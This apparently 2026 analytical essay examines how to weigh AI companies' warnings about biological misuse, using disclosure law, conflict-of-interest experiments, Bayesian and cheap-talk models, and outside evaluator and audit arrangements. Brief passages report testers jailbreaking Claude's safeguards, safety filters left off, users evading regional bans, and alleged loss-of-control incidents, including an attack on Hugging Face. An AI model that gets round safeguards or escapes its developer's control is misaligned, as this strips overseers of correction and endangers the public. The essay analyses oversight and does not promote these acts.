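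### AI law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has the most relevant rule. It bars developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. For biological weapons, catastrophic risk roughly means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help and so contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

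The rule covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance, which makes it unusually relevant to the three views. But it exempts any statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who honestly believed something unreasonable could therefore still break the law, at least in principle. In practice, the attorney general would need to know what evidence the company had at the time.

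Anthropic's silence about the laboratory probably did not violate SB 53. Its warnings were about what people could do by misusing Claude, and whether the company owned a laboratory had no bearing on whether they were true. The answer would be different if Anthropic, in a statement about how it managed biological risk, had denied doing physical experiments, but no one has reported such a denial.

Another part of SB 53 could matter more as the laboratory develops. It requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Using Claude to help run a biology laboratory would be internal use, so an assessment might cover it. But these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

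New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to the 2026 warnings. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about their required safety documents. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act has a narrower rule. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rule does not cover what a company tells the public in a blog post.

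| Standard | Main rule | Whether Anthropic had to disclose the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Medical journals | Authors list interests related to the paper's subject | No, because it published the warnings itself; in a journal, a sentence would have been advisable |
| Securities law | A prospectus may not omit required material facts or mislead by omission | Not when it gave the warnings; probably not in the prospectus either |
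| Biosafety rules | Laboratories register listed pathogens and toxins; those with NIH money need a biosafety committee | No, if Anthropic has described the work accurately |
| California's SB 53 | Developers may not materially mislead people about catastrophic risk | Probably not |

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. It treats an omission as deceptive if the omission is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and affect their choices. The laboratory could matter more under this test than under SB 53, because a drug company might hesitate to share its plans with a supplier that does its own biology. RedState points out that Anthropic's pharmaceutical partners will want to know what the company keeps and how it uses their discoveries.

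On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun weeks earlier, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The commission does not appear to have announced any charges or settlement, and there is no public sign that it is looking at the laboratory. The investigation is therefore not evidence that either company misled anyone.

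### Whether the laboratory was material to the warnings

Even if no law required disclosure, readers of the warnings might reasonably have wanted to know about the laboratory. Anthropic recommended that only trusted users get its most advanced biological capabilities. The company would help decide who those users were, while its own scientists competed with some of them for discoveries. Its scientists had already used an internal research version of Claude to design proteins. A rule that restricted outside biologists but not a developer's own staff would give Anthropic an advantage, and its laboratory would make that advantage more valuable.

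Anthropic also has a stake in how governments treat freely available models. Forkast argues that restricting access to biology capabilities lets Anthropic present itself as the company that submits to oversight, while anyone can download Evo 2, an open biology model. But the White House framework that Forkast describes exempts open models from federal security review and can delay closed ones by 30 days, so if Anthropic wanted a commercial advantage from federal rules, this framework did not provide it.

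The laboratory could also become a source of risk. Much of the reassurance about AI and biological weapons depends on the difficulty of physical work, which a chatbot can't do. Anthropic was trying to reduce that difficulty for scientists. Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew (2025) that once Claude was "superhuman" at the tasks around an experiment, it would be time to "close the loop" and let it sometimes run experiments in the laboratory. An official relying on practical skill as a barrier would want to know that a leading AI company was building a laboratory to automate that work.

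Results from the laboratory might also make Claude better at biology, though nobody has shown that they do. RedState quotes Stephanie Walter of HyperFRAME Research saying that Anthropic gets "a direct feedback loop and potentially valuable proprietary data".

The first argument against materiality is that the laboratory seems ordinary. Many biotech companies do BSL-2 work without announcing it, and Kauderer-Abrams called Anthropic's mix of in-house and outside experiments "typical", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*. Companies also routinely keep quiet about new research facilities so that competitors can't work out what they are doing.

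More importantly, Anthropic's commercial interest in biology was already public. At the June event it announced its own drug programmes, which R&D World described as partly a way to gain credibility with the drug companies it was selling to. Anthropic also states in its IPO prospectus that it works with nine of the ten largest pharmaceutical groups, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026). A reader who knew about the drug programmes and these customers would learn little more about the company's motives from hearing about the laboratory as well.

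That makes the commercial argument for materiality fairly weak. The argument about risk is stronger, but it depends more on what the laboratory might become than on what Anthropic says it does now, since human scientists still do the experiments. The omission was probably not material to most readers and investors, but it arguably was to officials deciding who should have access to powerful biological models, because they needed to know that the company advising them was also one of the users.

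Anthropic may have told those officials privately. If it did not, it should have. It could have told everyone with one sentence in the threat report.

### What the prospectus says about biology

Readers can compare Anthropic's prospectus, which carries legal liability, with its chief executive's essays and speeches. OpenAI's lawyers were also working on a share offering in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus by December 2026.

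Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 pages, compared with 38 in a SpaceX filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Their wording is more informative than their length.

| Subject | What Amodei said | What the prospectus says |
|---|---|---|
| Curing disease | In August, that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years | AI will greatly speed up medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's and other diseases |
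| The enzyme discovery | In September, that it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism" | Claude found a "molecular machine" that could perhaps become a new tool for biotechnology, possibly one that edits genes |
| Biological weapons | In January, that biology was the form of misuse he feared most, and that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas | People who wish to do harm can misuse AI "to design biological weapons", but Anthropic has strict guardrails |

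The prospectus wording in the table comes from Turner, who quotes the document at length. Amodei's August post comes from CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. Amodei made the September remark to the UN Security Council and the January claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His estimate resembles the 2.53-fold improvement in Anthropic's planning trial, which measured graders' marks. If that was his source, he overstated what the trial had found.

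thezvi thought the prospectus played the danger down, and on biological weapons it is certainly milder than the January essay. But it is also more cautious about cures and about the enzymes. US law protects many companies from lawsuits over forecasts if they add suitable warnings, but that protection does not cover a company's first share offering. Lawyers therefore had a reason to tone down Anthropic's hopes as well as its fears, and the mild wording is weak evidence that the company was hiding its view of the danger.

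Anthropic is franker about safeguards in its prospectus. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that people could use Anthropic's models to help develop chemical and biological weapons, and that its protections could "fail to operate as intended". Anthropic also told investors it could not guarantee that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These warnings are useful context for the company's conclusion, in the June system card, that its models had not crossed its threshold for new biological weapons.

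NDTV Profit adds that, according to Anthropic, someone could inadvertently disable its safeguards. Anthropic's biological filters had in fact been off for its contractors for eleven months. Describing a problem as a possibility after it has happened can mislead investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning of security failures in general terms after the company had discovered one. Anthropic is in a better position because it disclosed its lapse in August, two months before it filed.

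### What happens when advisers disclose their interests

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, an experiment on whether disclosure protects people who receive biased advice. They asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The students saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they received a suggestion from an adviser who could study it closely.

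Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when their estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict of interest. The averages below are rounded.

| Adviser's situation | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
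| Paid for accuracy | $16.50 | $14 |
| Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by about $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses rose by about $1. Advisers therefore gained from disclosure, and estimators did worse than they would have without it.

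Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised their numbers to compensate. Others may have felt that, having given fair warning, they had less of a duty to be honest, which psychologists call moral licensing. The estimators discounted the advice too little because they were influenced by the high number once they had heard it, and they had no way to know how much to subtract.

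The same researchers found similar effects in further experiments in 2011, but other studies have not always found them. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported an experiment in which disclosing an adviser's interests did not significantly change the advice or how much people trusted it.

Disclosure can help if advisers are free to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an arrangement that rewarded biased advice. Advisers who would have to disclose the arrangement were more likely to turn it down, so their advice improved. In 2009, Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure also worked better when recipients could punish biased advisers.

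Disclosure can make people follow advice that they trust less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed in 2013 that people felt awkward about rejecting advice from someone who had just admitted a conflict of interest, because refusing seemed like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or when someone else made the disclosure. Anyone reading a threat report alone feels little of this pressure, but an official who meets the company every month might feel a lot.

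Studies of people reading research have also produced mixed results. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that differed in quality and in who had paid for them. The 269 doctors who replied were considerably less willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial than when the NIH had. They marked down even the good industry trials, so readers can discount too much as well as too little. In 2019 Leslie John and colleagues told some of a medical journal's reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest and found no detectable effect on how they rated the papers.

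### The evidence on industry-funded trials

Medical researchers have tested on a large scale whether funding affects research. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices according to who paid for them.

| What the review compared | Industry-funded studies relative to others | Plausible range |
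|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies did. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion in either direction.

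Lundh and his colleagues found that the methods of industry-funded studies were about as good as those of other studies by the usual checks, and that industry-funded studies more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias may come from choices made before and after a trial is run, such as testing a drug against a weak alternative, leaving disappointing trials unpublished or writing a favorable conclusion to a mediocre result. Some of the difference could also be innocent, if companies mostly pay for large trials of products that already look promising.

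These results persisted even though medical journals had for years required authors to disclose their funding, so disclosure evidently did not remove the bias. But it made the bias measurable, because Lundh and his colleagues could not have compared the trials without knowing who had paid for them.

### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies have the same opportunity to choose flattering tests and hold back awkward results. The gap between results and conclusions also matters, because Anthropic usually writes both the tests and the summary that journalists quote. But there is no reason to expect the same ratios. Cochrane could draw on thousands of similar trials with different sponsors, whereas very few people have tested whether AI helps with dangerous biology, and companies paid for much of that work.

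A drug company almost always wants its drug to look good, but an AI company may want its model to look powerful to customers, safe to regulators and dangerous in the hands of competitors. Anthropic's biology laboratory gives the company a reason to want strict rules for others and loose ones for itself, and those interests could distort the same statement in opposite directions. A reader who learns about the laboratory therefore can't tell whether to take the company's warnings more or less seriously. The coin-jar estimators failed to correct for the bias in the advice they received even though they knew which way it leaned.

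The coin-jar advisers were also strangers who would never meet their estimators again and had no reputation to lose. Anthropic makes statements every month that people can compare, and competitors, journalists and former staff can contradict it, which probably limits how far it can exaggerate. But outsiders can't see the conversations behind a threat report, whereas the estimators could at least see the jar.

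Moral licensing is a plausible danger for a company that admits its conflicting incentives as openly as Anthropic does. Staff who have often read such admissions might feel they have dealt with the problem. There is no direct evidence that this has happened.

If Anthropic had announced its laboratory in the spring, most readers would probably have judged the September threat report much the same way. Officials and drug companies had more to gain from an early announcement because they could have acted on it. An official could have asked who reviewed the laboratory's work and whether its scientists used Claude without the usual filters, and a drug company could have negotiated a contract that limited the use of its data.

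## How to assess a company's statement about risk

A reader who knows that a company profits from a warning still has to decide how much of the warning to believe. The people who guessed at the coins in the jar knew their advisers were biased but corrected for it badly, partly because they couldn't tell how much to subtract. Probability theory can't supply the size of the correction, but it can show what the size depends on.

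### How far a warning should move a reader

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability after new evidence. Applied to a warning, it uses three quantities: the probability, before the warning, that the risk is real (the prior), how often the speaker warns when a risk is real, and how often the speaker warns when it isn't.

> chance after the warning = (prior × warns if real) ÷ (prior × warns if real + (1 − prior) × warns if not real)

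In this illustrative example, 100 of 1,000 possible risks are real, so the prior is 10 percent. A speaker with nothing at stake warns about 90 percent of the real risks and 10 percent of the other 900. She gives 90 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, so a risk she warns about has a 50 percent chance of being real.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible risks are real. A company that profits from warning might warn about 95 of the real risks and 540 of the others, so its warning raises the chance that a risk is real from 10 percent to only about 15 percent. A company that loses money by warning might warn about only 30 of the real risks and 45 of the others, so its warning raises the chance to 40 percent.

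| Speaker | Warns if the risk is real | Warns if it isn't | Chance after a warning | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 90% | 10% | 50% | About 1% |
| Profits from warning | 95% | 60% | About 15% | About 1% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 5% | 40% | About 8% |

The company that profits from a warning is slightly more likely than the neutral speaker to warn about a real danger. Its warnings are weaker evidence only because it also warns so often when there is no danger. Even so, its warning raises the chance that the danger is real from 10 to 15 percent. A profitable warning would be a sign that the danger is imaginary, as some critics believe, only if the company were more likely to warn about an imaginary danger than a real one.

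When a company would lose by warning about a risk, its silence offers almost no reassurance, because it lowers the chance that the risk is real only from 10 percent to about 8. This is the reasoning behind the complaint that companies leave out risks that would hurt their business. If a company never mentions that users may come to depend on its chatbot, a reader learns very little about whether they do.

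AI companies are hard to place in the table because the same warning can help them with investors and hurt them with regulators. A reader who thinks a company is equally likely to profit or lose from a warning should arrive at about 18 percent, much closer to the 15 percent for companies that profit than to the 40 percent for companies that lose. Companies that profit from warnings issue far more of them, so any particular warning probably came from one of those companies.

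Agreement between companies is weaker evidence than it seems. If a second neutral speaker gave the same warning based on separate evidence, the chance that the warning is true would rise from 50 to 90 percent. A second company that profits from warning would raise it only from 15 to about 22 percent, and by less if it relied on the first company's tests.

Nobody knows the true percentages for Anthropic or OpenAI. Estimating them would require many warnings with known outcomes, and few have been settled as clearly as the one about Mythos's hacking ability, which the UK AI Security Institute broadly confirmed. The formula is still useful because it reminds people to ask how often a company would give the same warning if there were no danger, which they tend to forget.

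### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is free to make, doesn't bind the speaker and can't be verified. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more and wants something slightly different. They found that the speaker gives only a range in which the truth lies, and that the talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

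A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose a company knows how dangerous its AI system is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the government wants precautions to match the danger exactly. The company wants them 10 points stricter, perhaps because they burden its competitors. If it named a figure, officials would assume it had added 10 and would subtract 10. The company would foresee this and add more, so officials would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

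The company can still credibly say "low" or "high", if "low" covers dangers up to 30 and "high" covers the rest. Officials respond with precautions at the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A company whose model is at 30 wants precautions of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which word it uses. A company does better by saying "low" if its model is below 30 and "high" if its model is above 30, so it has no reason to lie.

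If the company wanted precautions only 1 point stricter than officials did, it could credibly distinguish up to seven levels of danger. If it wanted them 25 or more points stricter, officials would learn nothing from its statement. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed can convey nothing.

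The ranges are also wider at the frightening end, because the company wants to push in that direction. In the example, "high" covers more than twice as much of the scale as "low". Amodei has suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in parts of weapons work. Until someone can check that claim, a cautious reader would take it to mean little more than "high", however precise it sounds.

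Real companies have reputations to protect, so they are less free to make false claims than the company in the model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from pure cheap talk, where the speaker can lie without penalty, to statements a listener can verify, where the speaker can keep quiet but can't lie.

### When silence counts against the speaker

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that a sceptical listener can learn a great deal from silence about facts that anyone could verify. Suppose an inspector grades every company's laboratory from A to E, and each company may publish its grade or withhold it. Companies with an A publish. Listeners then know that the silent companies have a B at best, so those with a B publish too, to avoid being taken for something worse. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues through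 C and D until only the companies with an E have nothing to gain by publishing.

Inferring bad news from a company's silence depends on conditions that often fail. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) list two of them. The company must have the information and everyone must know that it does, and disclosure must cost nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that never ran a test from one that ran it and withheld a bad result. Requiring companies to state whether they ran a particular test would therefore be useful even if they could keep the result private.

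Companies' silence about their training data fails the condition on cost, so even a company with fairly respectable data might keep quiet.

To interpret a company's silence about a test result, listeners also have to know which result the company would want to publicize. An AI company might want regulators, but not customers, to know that its model is poor at virology, so silence about the score could mean that the model did well or that it did badly.

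Finally, listeners have to be suspicious enough of what a company leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players underestimated how bad the withheld information was unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. Readers of system cards get almost no such feedback.

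The conditions nearly hold for the question of whether Anthropic's laboratory has a biosafety committee with outside members. Anthropic certainly knows the answer and could give it in one sentence. It may not have occurred to anyone there to mention it, but if officials asked directly and got no answer, they could reasonably assume that there was no such committee.

### Six questions, in order

These results suggest a sequence of questions. The order matters because a reader who starts with motives tends to stop there.

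1. **What exactly does the company claim?** It helps to restate the claim so that some observation could show it to be false. "Could support weapons development" and "we can no longer rule out serious help" are much weaker than the headlines that follow them. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a non-profit that tests models for deception proposes building outside reviews around a developer's stated safety claims, which the reviewers then try to verify or refute.
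2. **Who gains if people believe it?** The answer can differ between parts of one statement. A company may have little to gain from describing a danger and a lot to gain from the remedy it recommends a few pages later.
3. **What is missing?** Useful things to look for are the comparison group's score, the number of cases the company searched, the tests it didn't run and its own business in the field. The conditions for unravelling help to decide which gaps are suspicious.
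4. **What did it cost to say?** A cost is evidence of belief only if a company without the belief would have avoided it.
5. **Who else can check it, and has anyone done so?** An outsider who could in principle check a claim restrains the company a little, even before looking. One who has looked and may publish the answer is worth far more.
6. **What would the company have said if the result had been the opposite?** If it would have published something equally flattering, the statement carries little information. This is the nearest a reader can usually get to estimating the false alarms in Bayes' rule.

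One way to approach the last question is to compare a company's current statements with its earlier ones. If the company makes a new claim while its interests stay much the same, that claim probably has more to do with evidence than one it has repeated for years does.

### A checklist for reports on biological tests

System cards often give too little detail for readers to tell even what is missing. To address this, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and elsewhere. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the threat that a test relates to, how testers built and graded the test, how they got the model to do its best, how the model scored, how people scored, and what the developer concluded.

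A company should state in advance which test results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It should also disclose whether the model's safeguards were on during testing, because a developer that tests only the protected version can make its model look safer than it would be after a jailbreak. Finally, it should disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. A launch report with those last two details would have addressed much of what former OpenAI employees complained about.

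Some details are too dangerous to publish, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details privately with such institutes, though that doesn't help other experts who might have spotted a flaw.

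STREAM measures how well a company describes its tests, not whether the tests are any good, so a company could get full marks for perfectly describing a worthless test. The first version also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's planning trials. If it did, the 2.53-fold figure would not meet its requirement to report human scores, because the figure doesn't show how well the internet group did.

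### Government institutes

Governments can test models without wanting to sell them. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the first joint evaluation by the American and British AI safety institutes, published in November 2024, which tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model did worse than experts on questions about biological research, but better in some cases when it could use bioinformatics software. The testers also used jailbreaks to get answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

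Taxpayers pay for the tests run by government institutes, which choose their own staff and methods. But the American tests rested on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a company that disliked the results could cooperate less with later tests. This gives the institutes a mild reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised in his essay of 12 September 2026 to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at his company. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's, and can watch a model during training and question the people who make it.

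AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full control of what they write, no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and no payment that depends on their findings. More than 100 researchers and others in the field signed it.

Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first choice the same day, doesn't fit those conditions well. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building up the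 field over five years, so the $1 billion that The American Conservative described is not simply a fee.

The terms for METR are much stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR also has other funding. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

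Outside review of Anthropic's statements about biological risk has two important limits. METR is the strongest outside check on the company, but its staff can't see customer data, so they can't check Anthropic's weakest evidence, the threat reports, which consist largely of what customers typed. SecureBio, the biology specialist, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, but it has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding those rights after the review.

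Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but the details a company most wants to protect can also show how risky a model is.

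Anthropic had committed to much less before September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February requires an outsider to review a risk report only if the model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic also judges that it has redacted the report significantly.

OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had chosen Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring. It did not announce biology as a subject for any of the four. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it stresses its right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

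That right is valuable because Apollo faces considerable restrictions. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

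Evaluators also need employees who aren't afraid to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the remaining staff may well have become more careful about what they say.

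### Audit laws

Everything so far depends on the companies' consent. SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026, will remove some of that discretion. From January 2028 at the earliest, developers of the most powerful models must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

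The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do when their accounts are audited, so an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason not to be too difficult. But Illinois gives the auditor a right to whatever materials the work reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The audit also checks only whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that the law defines catastrophic risk by the model's contribution, such as helping with weapons or escaping its developer's control. An audit would therefore cover a biology laboratory only if the framework covered the use of the company's models there.

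Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that of the three states with frontier AI safety laws, Illinois, California and New York, only Illinois required independent audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. The comparison dates from July, and California legislators have worked on two bills about independent checks of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, so it may be out of date.

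Courts can find out more than any auditor, because they can order a company to hand over documents. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his allegation that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, it may reveal how many incidents were never made public.

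| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who may publish | Does it cover a company's own laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | The company, for its own tests and report | The company, if it asks an outside body to vouch for secret details; anyone can grade the report | The company | No |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The government, if the company agrees to the test | The institute, within its agreement with the company | No; they test models |
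| METR at Anthropic | Probably METR itself | Anthropic | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Possibly, through its scientists' use of Claude |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | No; it is reviewing a chapter of a report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic announced it | Nothing announced |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Unclear | OpenAI | The assessors, subject to redactions and other limits | No; they look at models and monitoring |
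| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy | Only if its safety framework does |
| California's SB 53 | No audit required | No audit required | The developer reports on itself | Perhaps, in confidential summaries about internal use |

None of these checks was designed to inspect an AI company's laboratory. An official who wanted to know whether Anthropic's biologists use Claude without filters would do best to ask METR to investigate, or to ask Anthropic.

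### Two warnings about biology

The six questions have different answers for Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes five cases of scientists using Claude for dual-use research, than for OpenAI's June 2025 warning that its upcoming models would reach its "High" level in biology.

| Question | Anthropic's threat report | OpenAI's warning |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Certain scientists used Claude in ways that could support weapons development | Future models will be able to help people with basic training make known biological threats |
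| Who gains? | Anthropic, if its plan for trusted users wins support | OpenAI, as a maker of powerful models and later as an investor in biodefence |
| What would a reader still want to know? | How Anthropic chose the five cases; that it ran a biology laboratory | What evidence led OpenAI to expect this; whether it already planned the investments |
| What did it cost? | Some embarrassment, since the scientists had got round its ban on their regions | Little at first; stricter safeguards a month later |
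| Who can check? | Very few people outside the company | Anyone able to run a careful trial on later models |
| What if the result had been the opposite? | Anthropic could have praised its safeguards | OpenAI would probably have kept rating its models below "High" |

Anthropic's claim is about past events. It is very unlikely to have invented the cases it published, because governments or competitors could expose them as false. The threat report is therefore strong evidence that the events happened, regardless of what Anthropic stood to gain.

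Anthropic's chapter about five biologists who used Claude is poor evidence that the danger is growing. Claude has so many users that the five most worrying biologists in any period would probably be cause for concern, and Anthropic could have written a similar chapter about them. If its investigators had found nobody, the company could have told customers that the filters were working. Either outcome would have suited Anthropic, so the chapter's existence shows little and its details matter more.

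The recommendation to limit advanced biology to trusted users deserves the most suspicion because it suited both Anthropic's product plans and its laboratory. A reader could accept every fact in the five cases and still want that advice from a source other than Anthropic.

OpenAI's warning is weaker evidence about the world at the time. It was a forecast about models that outsiders couldn't test, measured against a level that OpenAI had defined, so OpenAI could have made it almost as easily if it were false. The stricter safeguards OpenAI applied in July didn't confirm the forecast, because they were only a precaution. The trial with 153 novices didn't refute it either, because the forecast was about later models.

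The warning is better evidence of what OpenAI believed. Until then, the company had rated its models below "High" while it had broadly the same customers and competitors, so the change probably reflected something it had seen. It had also tied that rating to safeguards that cost money and annoy users. A company that only wanted to sound impressive could have issued a warning that didn't trigger such obligations.

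Independent specialists could settle much of the argument about Anthropic's cases by reading the conversations, but testing OpenAI's forecast would require a laboratory trial with newer models.

Officials often have to act before either happens, and their decision depends on more than how much they believe a warning. A 15 percent chance of a danger that could start an epidemic is enough to justify cheap precautions that also help against other threats, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. It is a much weaker reason to adopt a rule that would shut out other biologists but exempt the main source of the warning.
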